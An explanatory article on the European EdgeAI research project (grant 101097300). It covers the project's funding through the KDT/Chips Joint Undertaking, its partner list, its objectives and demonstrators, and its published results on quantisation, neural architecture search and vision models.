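# EdgeAI: the European research project on artificial intelligence in low-power local devices

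## What is EdgeAI, who takes part and who pays for it?

EdgeAI is a European research project on running artificial intelligence in small, low-power devices. Its full name is "Edge AI Technologies for Optimised Performance Embedded Processing" and its grant number is 101097300. Work began on 1 December 2022 with about fifty organisations in eleven countries. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, coordinates them. The EU, eight national governments and the partners fund its budget of about €35 million.

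Edge AI means running AI models on or near the device that collects the data, instead of in a distant data centre. The device may be a sensor, a phone, a factory controller or a server on the user's premises. It is usually used for inference, which means using a trained model to produce an answer. For example, a roadside camera with edge AI can count passing cars itself and send only the count, whereas a cloud system would need the video. *The EdgeAI project*, an article from the project itself in Innovation News Network, lists faster reactions, better privacy and less need for a constant connection as advantages. But small devices have little memory, computing power and energy. They also vary widely, so a model that runs well on one chip may need reworking for another.

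### The funding body and the call

EdgeAI's money comes through the Key Digital Technologies Joint Undertaking (KDT JU), which covered electronic components and systems. A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up by law with outside partners to fund research in one field. According to a KDT JU presentation, this one started on 30 November 2021 as the successor to an earlier electronics programme, ECSEL. The European Commission, the participating states and industry run it, with industry represented by the associations AENEAS, EPoSS and INSIDE.

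On 21 September 2023, the KDT JU became the Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU). The European Chips Act, the EU's law on semiconductors, entered into force that day and gave the body a much larger role, including pilot production lines for new kinds of chips. Chips JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report Year 2023* puts the new budget at €4,175 million, more than double the old one. EdgeAI's grant continued through the change, so some documents about the project name the KDT JU, some the Chips JU and some both.

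EdgeAI won its grant in the KDT JU's 2021 research call, under Focus Topic 1, on processing solutions for AI at the edge. *HORIZON-KDT-JU-2021-2-RIA-Focus-Topic-1*, a page from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding, lists a budget of €20 million for the topic. Applicants could submit proposals from 18 January to 27 April 2022, in a single stage. The topic asked for work centred on technology readiness levels 4 to 5, roughly the middle of a nine-step scale from basic principle to system proven in use. On 29 July 2022, AENEAS announced EdgeAI as one of thirteen winners in *KDT JU completes the selection of new projects from the Calls 2021* (2022). The Public Authorities Board, made up of the participating states and the Commission, had chosen the winners.

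In 2024, in Innovation News Network's *Edge AI*, the project described itself as "an implicit result of the European Chips Act initiative". The Act cannot have produced the call, because the Commission proposed it on 8 February 2022, three weeks after the call had opened, and the KDT JU was already amending the national rules for that call in December 2021. The applicants could have written their proposal with the Act in mind, since Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had announced the plan for a chips law in September 2021. But EdgeAI had been running for more than nine months when the Act took effect. The Chips JU's own report also separates the capacity building that came with the Act from broad research on electronic components and systems, "which was the mandate before the Chips Act", and EdgeAI belongs to that older research.

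FFG's *EdgeAI*, a project record at Austria's research funding agency, adds to the confusion by stating that the Act came into force in February 2022. The Act was only proposed that month.

### The money

A partner in a KDT JU project can draw on three sources of funding. The joint undertaking pays an EU grant, the partner's country may add top-up funding from its own budget and under its own eligibility rules, and the partner covers the rest. According to the call notices that Ideal-ist reproduces, the states kept revising their national rules while the call was open, applicants had to upload a separate spreadsheet for the national budgets, and large companies had to calculate their EU share by hand because the submission form could not handle their rates.

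According to the KDT JU presentation, the states put in one euro and the partners two for every euro from the EU (1:1:2). In actual calls, the partners' share has been somewhat lower than half. For the 15 grants from the 2022 calls, the Chips JU reports €177 million from the EU and €145 million from the states towards a total cost of €634 million, which leaves the partners with 49%. For the 22 projects selected in the 2023 calls, the EU share was €237 million and the states' share €241 million out of €827 million, which leaves the partners with 42%.

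EdgeAI has a total budget of €35.4 million, according to the project's first article in Innovation News Network. The EU contributes €11,654,020, according to *EdgeAI*, a page by the University of Bologna, one of the partners. That is about 33% of the project's budget and 58% of the €20 million listed for the whole topic. Split evenly among the 49 partners, the total budget would come to about €0.72 million each, including €0.24 million from the EU. These averages only give a sense of scale, because an even split is unlikely in a group that ranges from chip manufacturers to very small firms.

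That leaves about €23.7 million for the states and the partners together. Neither the project's articles nor the Bologna page gives the split, but it can be roughly estimated. If the states matched EU money at the rate of the 2022 calls, they paid about €9.5 million and the partners about €14.2 million. At the rate of the 2023 calls, each side paid about €11.9 million. The states could have paid less than either estimate, because one country with several partners is missing from the list of contributing states.

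EdgeAI's page on Zenodo, a public research archive, lists Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Norway as the sources of top-up funding. Germany is not listed, although five German organisations take part. The largest single budgets can be found in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, which lists each organisation's costs and EU contribution. The project's own publications give only totals.

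### The partners

The table below counts the organisations listed in November 2026 in the project's official record, CORDIS's *Helping Europe transition to an era of intelligent processing solutions*. The count includes the coordinator and every organisation that has left the project. "Small firms" are those that declared themselves small or medium-sized enterprises when they signed up.

| Country | Organisations listed | Small firms among them | Participation ended | State gives top-up funding |
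|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Italy | 9 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Norway | 7 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Germany | 5 | 3 | 0 | no |
| Greece | 5 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Netherlands | 5 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Austria | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Switzerland | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Latvia | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 1 | at first |
| Total | 51 | 14 | 5 | |

Small firms make up 27% of the entries, a little below both the Chips JU's programme-wide target of at least a third and the 31% it reached across the projects it funded in 2023.

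SINTEF's coordinator for the project is Ovidiu Vermesan, chief scientist at its digital division (SINTEF, 2022). The Austrian group is the best documented, because FFG describes what each member does. Two chip makers, Infineon Technologies Austria and ams OSRAM, try out the technology in semiconductor production. Infineon is extending a database of production knowledge that it began in an earlier EU project. ams OSRAM works on methods to estimate the outcome of a manufacturing step from machine data in real time. SoftwareCube, a small firm, contributes expertise in collecting and preparing data from production machines. TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, works with Infineon to measure how production parameters depend on one another.

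The University of Bologna takes part through its departments of electrical engineering and psychology, and the University of Cagliari also does research for the project. The research institute EDI in Riga leads the work on mobility, one of the five industrial sectors in which the partners test their results. Four of the eleven entries on the French list are in or near Reims, which fits the project's plan to try edge AI in champagne production. CORDIS also lists partners in several centres of the European chip industry, including Leuven, Grenoble, Agrate Brianza and Eindhoven.

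Sources give different numbers of partners. The project description on CORDIS gives 48 organisations. The first Innovation News Network article and the project's progress report for 2024, CORDIS's *Edge AI Technologies for Optimised Performance Embedded Processing*, both give 49. *A glimpse on the EdgeAI project* (Busia and Vermesan, 2025) gives 42. None of these sources gives a counting method.

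The counts differ partly because "partner" can mean several things. Of the 51 entries on CORDIS, two are Swiss organisations that contribute to the work but did not sign the grant agreement. Another six are affiliates, which are legally linked to a participant and did not sign either. The coordinator and the 48 listed participants, including affiliates, add up to 49. The figure of 42 may come from subtracting the five entries that have left and the five remaining affiliates from all 51, which gives 41. This reconstruction does not fit perfectly because the list has changed. In May 2026, CORDIS still showed 47 participants and listed the firm in Cannes as active.

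CORDIS now marks that firm as having left, along with one organisation in Luxembourg and three in Norway (one in Gjøvik and two in Fredrikstad), but gives no reasons. The two in Fredrikstad were a participant and an affiliate, and another participant and another affiliate in the same town remain on the list, so a company reorganisation is as plausible as a real loss. The project's first article acknowledges funding from Luxembourg, but the 2024 article, published five quarterly issues later, does not, and neither does any later funding notice. Luxembourg had only one organisation in the project, so its exit reduced the number of countries from eleven to ten.

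### Timeline, labels and names

The partners planned to work for 37 months, from 1 December 2022 to 31 December 2025, but the project later received six more months. FFG's August 2026 record for Infineon gives a duration of 43 months and an end date of 30 June 2026, and its record for SoftwareCube has the same end date. FFG's July 2024 record for Infineon still had the original end date, so the extension came after that. In August 2026, FFG still listed the end of 2025 as the end date for TU Wien, and it listed both TU Wien's and Infineon's parts as running although both end dates had passed.

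The only known account of the project's final review meeting is a short, undated notice from EDI. Over two days, the partners presented their results to the reviewers and an EU project officer, demonstrated the technology and explained how they plan to exploit it. The notice does not include the reviewers' verdict.

The project's descriptions of its own importance should be read with some care. The most common label is "key initiative", which appears on CORDIS, on partners' websites and in the articles, nearly always in the same sentence. That sentence comes from the project's statement of its objectives, so its appearance on an EU website doesn't mean that the EU assessed the project that way. "Large-scale" appears in the 2024 progress report and in the article of the same year. "Flagship" doesn't appear in either of the CORDIS texts or in AENEAS's announcement of the award.

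EdgeAI's budget of €35.4 million is ordinary for its funder. The average total cost was a little higher, at about €42 million for the 15 grants from the 2022 calls and about €38 million for the 22 projects from the 2023 calls. The project claims to be "one of the largest European initiatives". This may still be true within edge AI, a much narrower field, but the article that makes the claim includes no comparison.

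CORDIS also lists a separate project called EdgeAI-Trust, which has a German coordinator and grant number 101139892. The grant number is the safest way to tell the two projects apart, but it is sometimes given incorrectly. EDI's page on EdgeAI has the correct number, 101097300, in its heading but a wrong one, 101112295, in the funding notice at the bottom. A second EDI page, *EdgeAI*, from the institute's robotics group, repeats the mistake.

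## What was the project meant to build, and where was it to be tried?

EdgeAI's partners set out to develop chips, circuit boards, wireless links, software and design methods for running AI on small devices. They planned to try the results in 20 demonstrators (working trial systems) in five industrial sectors. According to the official objective on CORDIS, the work was meant to make edge AI a viable alternative to centralised computing. The project's six published objectives contain no numerical targets, and the partners' descriptions of their main demonstrators give tasks and designs but no performance figures.

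### Fitting a model into a small device

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. On a small device, the model has to fit in memory, answer in time and use no more power than the device can supply. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a method called quantisation. If they use too few bits, the model makes many more mistakes.

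Ana Pinzari and colleagues at Université Grenoble Alpes measured how using fewer bits per weight affects the accuracy of one small network, in a chapter of *Advancing Edge Artificial Intelligence* (Vermesan and Marples, 2024), a book from the project. The network has about 478,000 weights and sorts greyscale images into 58 classes. It takes up 1.9 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per weight and a quarter of that at 8 bits, where it still classified about 97% of images correctly. Accuracy was 96% at 4 bits but only 76% at 2 bits. A version with 1-bit weights in the middle layers and 4-bit weights in the first and last reached 94.6%.

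The same network ran at very different speeds on different hardware. On Google's Coral board, a chip made for neural networks processed 902 images per second, while the board's ordinary processor handled 32. The STM32MP1, a low-power board, handled five or six. Energy use per image ranged from about 3 millijoules on the Coral's neural-network chip to 232 on the STM32MP1. The chapter gives 983 millijoules for a fourth type of hardware, a reconfigurable chip, but this must be a slip, because the stated 178 images per second at 1.75 watts works out to about 10 millijoules per image.

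Each board also needed its own version of the network. The Coral's special chip required 8-bit whole numbers and an extra conversion step, while the graphics processor on an NVIDIA Jetson board used 16-bit decimals. For the reconfigurable chip, the team retrained the network at low precision and then generated a separate circuit for each layer. A toolchain is the set of programs that does such conversions. A manufacturer that changes chips may have to repeat the conversion and measure accuracy, speed and power again.

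### Three layers of devices

The project divides local computing into three layers, which Busia and Vermesan define by the kind of device:

- **Micro-edge:** microcontrollers built into sensors and actuators, such as a battery-powered soil sensor.
- **Deep-edge:** devices with more computing power, such as phones, gateways that connect sensors to a network, and the controllers that run factory machines.
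- **Meta-edge:** small but powerful servers on the user's premises, which combine several kinds of processor.

One application can use all three. In a factory, for example, a sensor could detect an unusual vibration, a gateway could identify the likely cause, and a local server could retrain the model on a month of recordings.

The partners planned to combine many types of processor across these layers. A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many similar calculations at once. A tensor processing unit (TPU), built for the arithmetic of neural networks, is an example of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for a single purpose. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A system on chip puts several such units on one piece of silicon, and a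 system on module puts them on one small circuit board. The abbreviation NPU stands for neuromorphic processing unit in the project's first article in Innovation News Network, but for neural processing unit in the 2024 article.

The 2024 article suggests that pairing two processors of different power and efficiency could save energy. For example, if a small 10-milliwatt processor monitored for movement all day and woke a 2-watt processor 1% of the time, the pair would draw 30 milliwatts on average, compared with 2 watts if the large processor ran continuously.

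### How neuromorphic hardware saves energy

An ordinary chip usually calculates every layer of a neural network in full for every input, while neuromorphic hardware imitates the way nerve cells signal. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that doesn't spike triggers no further calculation. Since a spike is either present or absent, the chip can also add weights instead of multiplying them, which takes less energy.

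Suppose 1,000 inputs feed 100 neurons. An ordinary chip does 100,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. If only 50 inputs spike, a neuromorphic chip does 5,000 additions. But spiking networks often process an input over several time steps. With 20 steps and 50 spikes in each, the chip does 100,000 additions, and most of the saving is gone. The approach therefore works best when little is happening most of the time, as with many sensors.

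At CEA, a French research organisation, engineers work with biologists on hardware of this kind in CEA's own edge AI programme. EdgeAI partners investigated a way to speed up spiking networks and a partly analogue circuit for ordinary neural networks, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the progress report for 2024. In an analogue circuit, resistors can represent the network's weights, and the currents through them add up without digital arithmetic. The report gives no energy measurements for either approach.

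### The objectives and the call

In plain words, the project's six objectives were to:

1. develop secure platforms for edge AI that include both hardware and software;
2. provide energy-saving methods that work with different chips and operating systems;
3. improve chips and modules that combine several processor cores, for use in industry;
4. design hardware, software and algorithms together, on open platforms;
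5. make systems reconfigurable, so that owners can update them and keep them longer;
6. make edge AI trustworthy and explainable, able to respond in real time and to keep learning while in use.

According to FFG's project record, these objectives are exactly in line with the call. The table compares them with the call's technical requirements, as reproduced by Ideal-ist. The ratings in the last column are a judgement based on the wording.

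| What the call demanded | Closest objective | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient processing and new processor architectures | Better multi-core chips and modules | Good |
| Neuromorphic or other unusual computing within ordinary systems | Better multi-core chips and modules, with "hybrid architectures" | Partial |
| Middleware, the software between the operating system and the application | Secure hardware and software platforms | Good |
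| Tools that search for good designs automatically | Designing hardware and software together | Partial |
| Security, trustworthiness and explainability | Secure platforms; trustworthy and explainable AI | Good |
| Learning on the device, including the reuse of earlier training | AI that keeps learning while in use | Partial |
| Virtualisation, which lets software run independently of the hardware beneath it | Methods for different operating systems | Weak |
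| Chiplets and interposers | None | None |
| Advanced memory management | None | None |

Chiplets are small chips that manufacturers make separately and combine into a larger one, often on a finely wired base called an interposer. The call included a request for them so that designers could build chips for many applications from one family of parts. The closest phrase in the project's articles is "modular chip platforms", which could mean several things. The 2024 progress report mentions research on circuits but not on chiplets. Some partners may still have worked on them, since six short objectives can't cover every task.

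Other gaps look smaller when the reported work is included. For example, the progress report mentions neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps those that suit a given device. This covers part of the demand for automatic design tools. The objective on reconfigurable systems adds a longer service life, which the call's list does not demand separately.

Under the call text, proposals "need to address" a list of topics that includes chiplets. But the funders accepted EdgeAI, so they evidently didn't require a separate objective for each topic.

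The call centred on technology readiness levels 4, where a technology works in the laboratory, and 5, where it works in a realistic environment. According to FFG's record, EdgeAI's development was to end at level 5, so even a fully successful demonstrator would need more work before a company could sell it.

### From requirements to trials

The partners organised the technical work so that the demonstrators' needs would shape the technology. The first work package covered requirements. According to the project's list of results on CORDIS, its initial report set out a common method, and five more applied it to the five sectors. Each demonstrator has functional requirements, which describe what it must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed, energy use and security. For a roadside camera, counting vehicles would be a functional requirement, and running for a month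 on one battery a non-functional one.

These specifications fed into the second work package, on architecture and system design, the third, on circuits and modules, and the fourth, on software frameworks for edge AI. The partners then had to combine the parts in the demonstrators and check them against the performance indicators from the first stage. Finally, they planned to compare the sectors and draw up a common road map, including problems that would remain after the project.

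The specifications were ready by the end of 2024. The progress report doesn't give the indicators or their target values, so readers can't tell how close any demonstrator was to its goals.

### Five sectors

The project calls its sectors "value chains". With 20 demonstrators, there are four per sector on average. The first article in Innovation News Network describes the plans for each:

- **Digital industry:** monitoring and controlling production with data from sensors and cameras.
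- **Energy:** predicting consumption, detecting faults and unusual use, and scheduling appliances.
- **Agri-food and beverage:** monitoring champagne production.
- **Mobility:** helping drones, ground vehicles and roadside equipment to perceive their surroundings and work together.
- **Digital society:** recognising what people are doing or intend to do, so that buildings and other surroundings can respond.

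These descriptions are broad, especially for energy and digital society, but more detail is available for a few systems. In digital industry, for example, a chapter by Claudio Cantone and Alberto Faro in Vermesan and Marples covers the inspection of printed circuit boards. In one set-up, each of five cameras has a small computer that checks for defects on the spot. A server uses the images to improve the detection model and periodically sends the new version to the cameras.

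### Chip production in Austria

The two Austrian demonstrators are also in digital industry. ams OSRAM's covers virtual metrology, in which the company estimates production results from machine data. This could let a factory measure fewer products and correct a process while it is running. FFG's record describes the planned system as a digital twin, a computer model of the production step that is updated to match the real one. ams OSRAM planned to work on it directly with SoftwareCube.

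Infineon Austria's demonstrator is its database of production knowledge. Engineers often record what they know about faults and their causes in text and diagrams, which a computer can't readily use. Infineon planned to extract the logical connections with language-processing software and store them as causal networks, which could, for example, link a worn machine part to a resulting change in layer thickness. SoftwareCube was to help add live machine data. TU Wien was to use digitised diagrams from planned experiments for its measurements of production parameters.

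The 2024 progress report describes three approaches that would suit this task, although it doesn't name the partner or demonstrator involved. In the first, a program finds boxes, lines and text in a diagram and then combines them. In the second, a large AI model does the whole job. In the third, a language model extracts the features and a separate module interprets them.

In both Austrian systems, the partners wanted to combine predictions from very different types of model. They aimed to validate the systems where they would be used. FFG's record doesn't specify the processors or which of the three layers the models would run on. It also gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the two systems would reduce the number of measurements or faulty products.

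### Champagne from vineyard to bottling

The champagne demonstrators were to detect problems at every step from the vineyard to the bottling line. Several subsystems, built from connected sensors and AI with neuromorphic accelerators, cover different steps. The university in Reims is among the French partners. Three of its researchers, Lilian Hollard, Lucas Mohimont and Luiz Angelo Steffenel, wrote the chapter on lightweight image-recognition networks in the project's book.

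This work has a forerunner in *Innovative Vineyards Environmental Monitoring System Using Deep Edge AI*, a paper from before the project that presents a system for the champagne house Vranken-Pommery. The paper gives climate change and demand for higher yields as reasons to monitor vineyards more closely. Slides from the University of Reims (2023) add that champagne makers work under strict rules, value tradition and do many tasks by hand. The slides also note that a trained model is often simple to run, even when training it took a lot of computing power.

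Vineyards seem a good fit for neuromorphic hardware, since a field sensor may record little of interest for hours. But the project's article doesn't name the accelerator, and it reports neither energy savings nor detection rates. Results from the earlier system wouldn't show how well the hardware planned for EdgeAI performs.

### EDI's mobile robots

EDI leads two of the mobility demonstrators. One is the "Cognitive Mobile Multi-Agent Platform", a system for several robots or vehicles that work together. EDI planned to use deep learning to develop the platform's perception and action capabilities with Belgian partners. The platform was also meant to have basic reactions that work without detailed planning, and AI that plans routes for the whole group.

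A chapter by EDI researchers in Vermesan and Marples proposes a design for robots that follow spoken or written commands. It doesn't name the demonstrator, but several of its authors work on EdgeAI at EDI. A language model combines the user's command with a map of where objects are, then passes a plan to a second module, which checks whether the robot can physically carry it out. If the robot can't, the second module requests a new plan; otherwise it performs the task by combining simple movements such as reaching for an object and closing a gripper.

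The plan was to run the language model locally, because a robot that needs a constant cloud connection isn't really autonomous. This was hard to do in 2023, when the chapter was written. The chapter cites research suggesting that some useful abilities appear only in models with at least 100 billion weights, which need GPUs too powerful for a robot to carry. It leaves the choice of model open and allows for running it on a nearby group of computers.

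In June 2024, the EDI team presented the architecture and the planned hardware and software to the other partners, according to EDI's notice of the meeting. EDI's robotics group reports that the institute has since built a perception system for outdoor use that identifies and locates objects and can run on local devices. The group's short description lists software tools such as PyTorch and ROS2, but not the robots, the processor, the speed or the error rate. It also doesn't mention a trial with several robots, which was the purpose of the planned platform.

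### Roadside units on a radio mesh

EDI's other demonstrator consists of low-power roadside sensing units that interpret their own data. EDI planned to develop them with German and Greek partners and connect them by LoRa, a radio technology that trades speed for long range and low energy use. The German firm IMST (2025) is developing a LoRa network for EdgeAI from existing hardware and new communication software. The firm names wildfire detection as another possible use.

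LoRa devices in Europe often use frequencies around 868 megahertz, where rules limit how long each device may transmit. Under a 1% limit, a unit could send for only about 14 minutes a day. The 2.4-gigahertz band has no such limit and is available worldwide, but its signals don't travel as far. IMST therefore uses a mesh, in which units pass messages to one another. *On the Support of the 2.4 GHz Band in the LoRaWAN Standard* (2024) lists the lack of transmission limits and the higher data rates as advantages of the band. At the time, the main LoRa network standard, LoRaWAN, did not yet include it.

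Even at 2.4 gigahertz, LoRa is far too slow for video. A chapter on LoRa in Vermesan and Marples gives data rates of 0.2 to 203 kilobits per second for the 2.4-gigahertz version. A camera that produces 5 megabits per second would generate 54 gigabytes a day. At the top rate, a link could carry about 2.2 gigabytes a day, so one day of video would take almost 25 days to send, compared with about 68 years at the lowest rate.

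The unit therefore has to interpret the images itself and send only the results. If it sends 20 bytes for each passing vehicle (enough for a time, a type and a direction), 10,000 vehicles a day produce 200 kilobytes. That is 270,000 times less than the video. Even the slowest link could send the results in a little over two hours, not counting the extra data for addressing and error correction. In a mesh, every relay repeats the message, so the total radio traffic grows with each relay.

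This arrangement suits traffic counts better than emergency warnings. According to the LoRa chapter, messages in such a mesh can arrive late or not at all, which rules out uses with strict real-time requirements.

In 2024, EdgeAI's partners reported two new designs for wireless nodes, one for lower frequencies and one for the 2.4-gigahertz mesh. They were also developing a hardware platform that combines several processors, sensors and a mesh connection. An undated EDI notice from a project assembly mentions that both mobility demonstrators were presented but gives no results.

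EDI has published test results for a roadside unit from a different EU project, AUGMENTED CCAM. The unit uses a thermal camera to warn automated vehicles about people they can't yet detect. EDI reports that it correctly classified 88% of cases in a test video and located people with an average error of 0.73 metres. Like the EdgeAI units, it processes images locally and sends only short messages. But it uses a Jetson computer and either a 5G or a direct radio link to the vehicle, and EDI says its energy efficiency still needs to improve. The results show that EDI can build roadside units that interpret images locally, but not that it can do so on the low power planned for EdgeAI.

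## What has the project produced, and how far can it be checked?

Seven research papers from 2023 to 2026 have a documented link to EdgeAI. Six acknowledge its grant, and CORDIS lists the seventh. They cover smaller image-recognition networks, motion sensors, circuit diagrams and the training of large vision models. Only one of the six that acknowledge the grant includes a speed test on an edge device. The project has also produced a book, requirements reports and management plans, but its public documents don't identify a chip, standard or commercial product that came out of it.

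### Fewer bits per weight

One million weights take up 4 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each, 1 megabyte at 8 bits and 0.5 megabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation makes the rounding coarser, since 8 bits allow only 256 values and 4 bits only 16. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart at 8 bits and 0.13 apart at 4 bits. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.302 at 8 bits but 0.333 at 4 bits. Such errors do less harm in some parts of a network than in others, so engineers can save space by mixing precisions.

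Neural architecture search can also change the network's design. Training every candidate design separately would take too long, so most search methods train one large network that contains all the candidates. The candidates share its weights, which can make their ranking unreliable.

Many designers search for a network at full precision and quantise it afterwards, which can lead them to pick the wrong one. Suppose network A scores 73% before quantisation and 68% after it, while network B scores 72% before and 71% after. A full-precision search selects A, although B would work better on the device. A quantisation-aware search compares the networks after quantisation and selects B.

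### The 2024 architecture search

Lu, Rayo Torres Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Quantization-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Efficient Deep Learning*, made such a search cheap enough for image segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The team, from the chip maker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, worked in four steps:

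1. They divided an existing network, DeepLabV3, into six blocks and trained alternatives for each block to imitate the original's output.
2. They quantised the weights of every alternative to 8, 6 and 4 bits without further training, then used 20 images to measure how far its output was from the original's.
3. They entered the errors and sizes in tables and removed any alternative that was worse than another on both counts. For 8-bit networks, they could use running time instead of size.
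4. They combined the remaining blocks into the best network within a given limit, retrained it and quantised it.

Each of the 18 layers had six possible designs. This allows about 100 trillion networks if every layer can vary independently, but the six blocks have only about 3,200 alternatives in total. The search across all three precisions took 49 hours on one graphics processor, nearly all of it for measuring the quantised blocks. Removing the inferior alternatives cut the final search from 14 hours per network to a few seconds.

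The team tested the results on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged. If the prediction and the correct answer each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%.

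The most accurate 8-bit network reached 72.0%, about 4.2 percentage points more than DeepLabV3 at 8 bits, and was slightly smaller. Another 8-bit network was about 25% smaller than DeepLabV3 and slightly more accurate. A third ran 17.6% faster on NXP's i.MX8M Plus, a processor for edge devices, also without losing accuracy. With mixed precision, the search found a network that was 33% smaller and 0.6 points more accurate. These gains come from different networks, so they can't be added together.

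The 33% is a calculated saving in storage. The i.MX8M Plus can't speed up calculations with fewer than 8 bits, so the team had no speed results for mixed precision. The team didn't report energy use either. The search also used 20 images from the validation set used for the final scores, although so few images probably made little difference.

A bigger gap is that the paper does not include an otherwise identical search that leaves quantisation until the end. Some of the improvement over DeepLabV3 must come from better layer designs, so without this comparison it is unclear how much comes from considering quantisation early. The 8-bit search did beat two other methods that the team had adapted to choose among quantised networks, but it took 19 hours, while they took 11 and 12.

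### Motion sensors for lighting

According to Pijlman (2024), in *Efficient machine learning for motion sensing for lighting applications*, a motion sensor that switches on a lamp has to react in about 0.6 seconds and should raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. With more false alarms, the lights in an empty office building would keep coming on at night. Once the lamp is on, the sensor can miss many small movements, because it only has to notice one before the timer runs out.

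Pijlman, who works at the lighting company Signify and at Eindhoven, had about 46 minutes of microwave recordings with motion and nearly 7,500 hours without. A model trained the standard way, with equal weight for both kinds, detected 49% of the movements in the test data. But it raised a false alarm in 0.83% of the 3.2-second recordings without motion, or about one every six minutes.

The new method uses two models. A simple filter based on signal energy removes most of the quiet recordings, and a small neural network classifies the rest. The training penalty depends directly on the targets of detecting at least 50% of movements and raising at most one false alarm per 40 hours. Recordings that the model already classifies clearly enough add nothing to the penalty, so the program can skip them. Pijlman reports that this made training about 100 times faster.

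Detection stayed at 49%, one point below the target, a difference of about three recordings in a test set of 290. False alarms fell to 0.0011% of recordings, or about one every 81 hours. The paper sets a limit of one every 40 hours and equates this with 0.0044% of recordings. That percentage is actually one every 20 hours, but the result is within both limits.

These targets apply only to a lamp that is already on. Pijlman writes that more work is needed to see whether the method can meet the stricter requirements for switching a lamp on. The model is meant for simple microprocessors, but the paper gives no figures for its memory use, speed or energy use on such a chip.

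### Reading timing diagrams

EdgeAI's results page on CORDIS lists only one research paper and doesn't give its title. The paper's authors and venue match those of *TD-Magic*, which Jie He and three colleagues presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2023. TD-Magic turns a picture of a timing diagram, which shows when the signals in a digital circuit change, into a formal specification of which events must come before others. For example, a request must arrive before the reply. Other software can then check a circuit against that specification.

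He, Kenbeek and colleagues (2025) explain in *TD-Interpreter* that TD-Magic has a narrow use because only a tiny fraction of diagrams show the order of events explicitly, and because its separate modules and fixed rules limit how well it handles large pictures. Its successor is a language model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images. A company can run it on its own computers, which matters because circuit designs are often confidential.

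Since no suitable training data existed, the team wrote software that generated about 222,000 diagrams with questions and answers. The team also wrote 310 types of harder questions by hand, partly based on a survey of 31 hardware specialists. About 10,000 examples were enough for training, which took 17 hours on eight data-centre GPUs. The model's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 13.9 to 95.9.

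That score probably overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar task. The test diagrams were new, but they came from the same generator as the training diagrams, and the types of question were the same. The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gives worked examples but no overall score. Some of these examples are hard for people too. Only one of five participants who said they knew a common communication protocol correctly explained a delay in one diagram.

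### Segmentation with fewer tokens

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. These models compare every token with every other, so the amount of computation grows quickly with image size. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 1,024 tokens and about a million comparisons per layer. Halving the number of tokens cuts the comparisons to a quarter.

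*ALGM* (Norouzi, Orlova and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of tokens by merging similar ones. In the first layer, it merges groups of four similar neighbouring tokens, such as those in a patch of clear sky. In a middle layer, it also merges similar tokens from different parts of the image. It records which tokens it merged so that it can still label every part of the image.

Merging raised the speed of three existing segmentation methods by an average of 39% on the ADE20K dataset, and their accuracy (mIoU) by 0.7 points. With settings chosen for speed, one large model went from 10 to 20 images per second with no loss of accuracy. Merging improves accuracy partly by averaging out noise and partly by giving large, uniform areas less influence. Accuracy fell when the team disabled either effect.

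On Cityscapes, ALGM was slower than an earlier technique called CTS. At the same accuracy, the large model processed 8.6 images per second with ALGM and 13.2 with CTS. The speed tests ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, mostly with 32 images at a time. An edge camera has a far weaker chip and often handles one image at a time, so its speedup from ALGM could be quite different.

### Training large vision models

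The Eindhoven group's later EdgeAI papers are about vision foundation models (VFMs), large networks that learn general features from many images before engineers adapt them to a task. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, April 2025) examines unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), a way to adapt such a model to a new setting without labelling new images. The model learns from labelled images, such as scenes from a computer game, and from unlabelled images of the real streets where it will work. It generates provisional labels for the real images and learns from those with high confidence scores.

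With labelled images from one computer game, UDA scored 8.0 mIoU points higher on Cityscapes than ordinary training on those images alone. The gain was only 1.8 points with three synthetic datasets, and with several collections of real street scenes, UDA scored 0.3 points lower. Because simpler training performs almost as well, Englert and colleagues doubt that UDA is a key technology for self-driving cars.

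UDA was more useful for limiting the effect of poorly chosen training data. When the team swapped one of the three synthetic datasets for another, ordinary training lost 3.8 points and UDA only 0.7. UDA also reached 85.1% with labels for 186 Cityscapes images, the same as a model trained with all the labels. That score is 13 points above the best network in the 2024 architecture search, but the model is much larger, and the study didn't try to run it on an edge device.

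*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, August 2026) compared seven ways to train a vision model without labels. Each run took 144 to 224 GPU-hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The original version of DINOv2, one of the seven methods, took about 22,000. "Limited resources" therefore means fewer GPU-hours in a data centre, not training on a small device.

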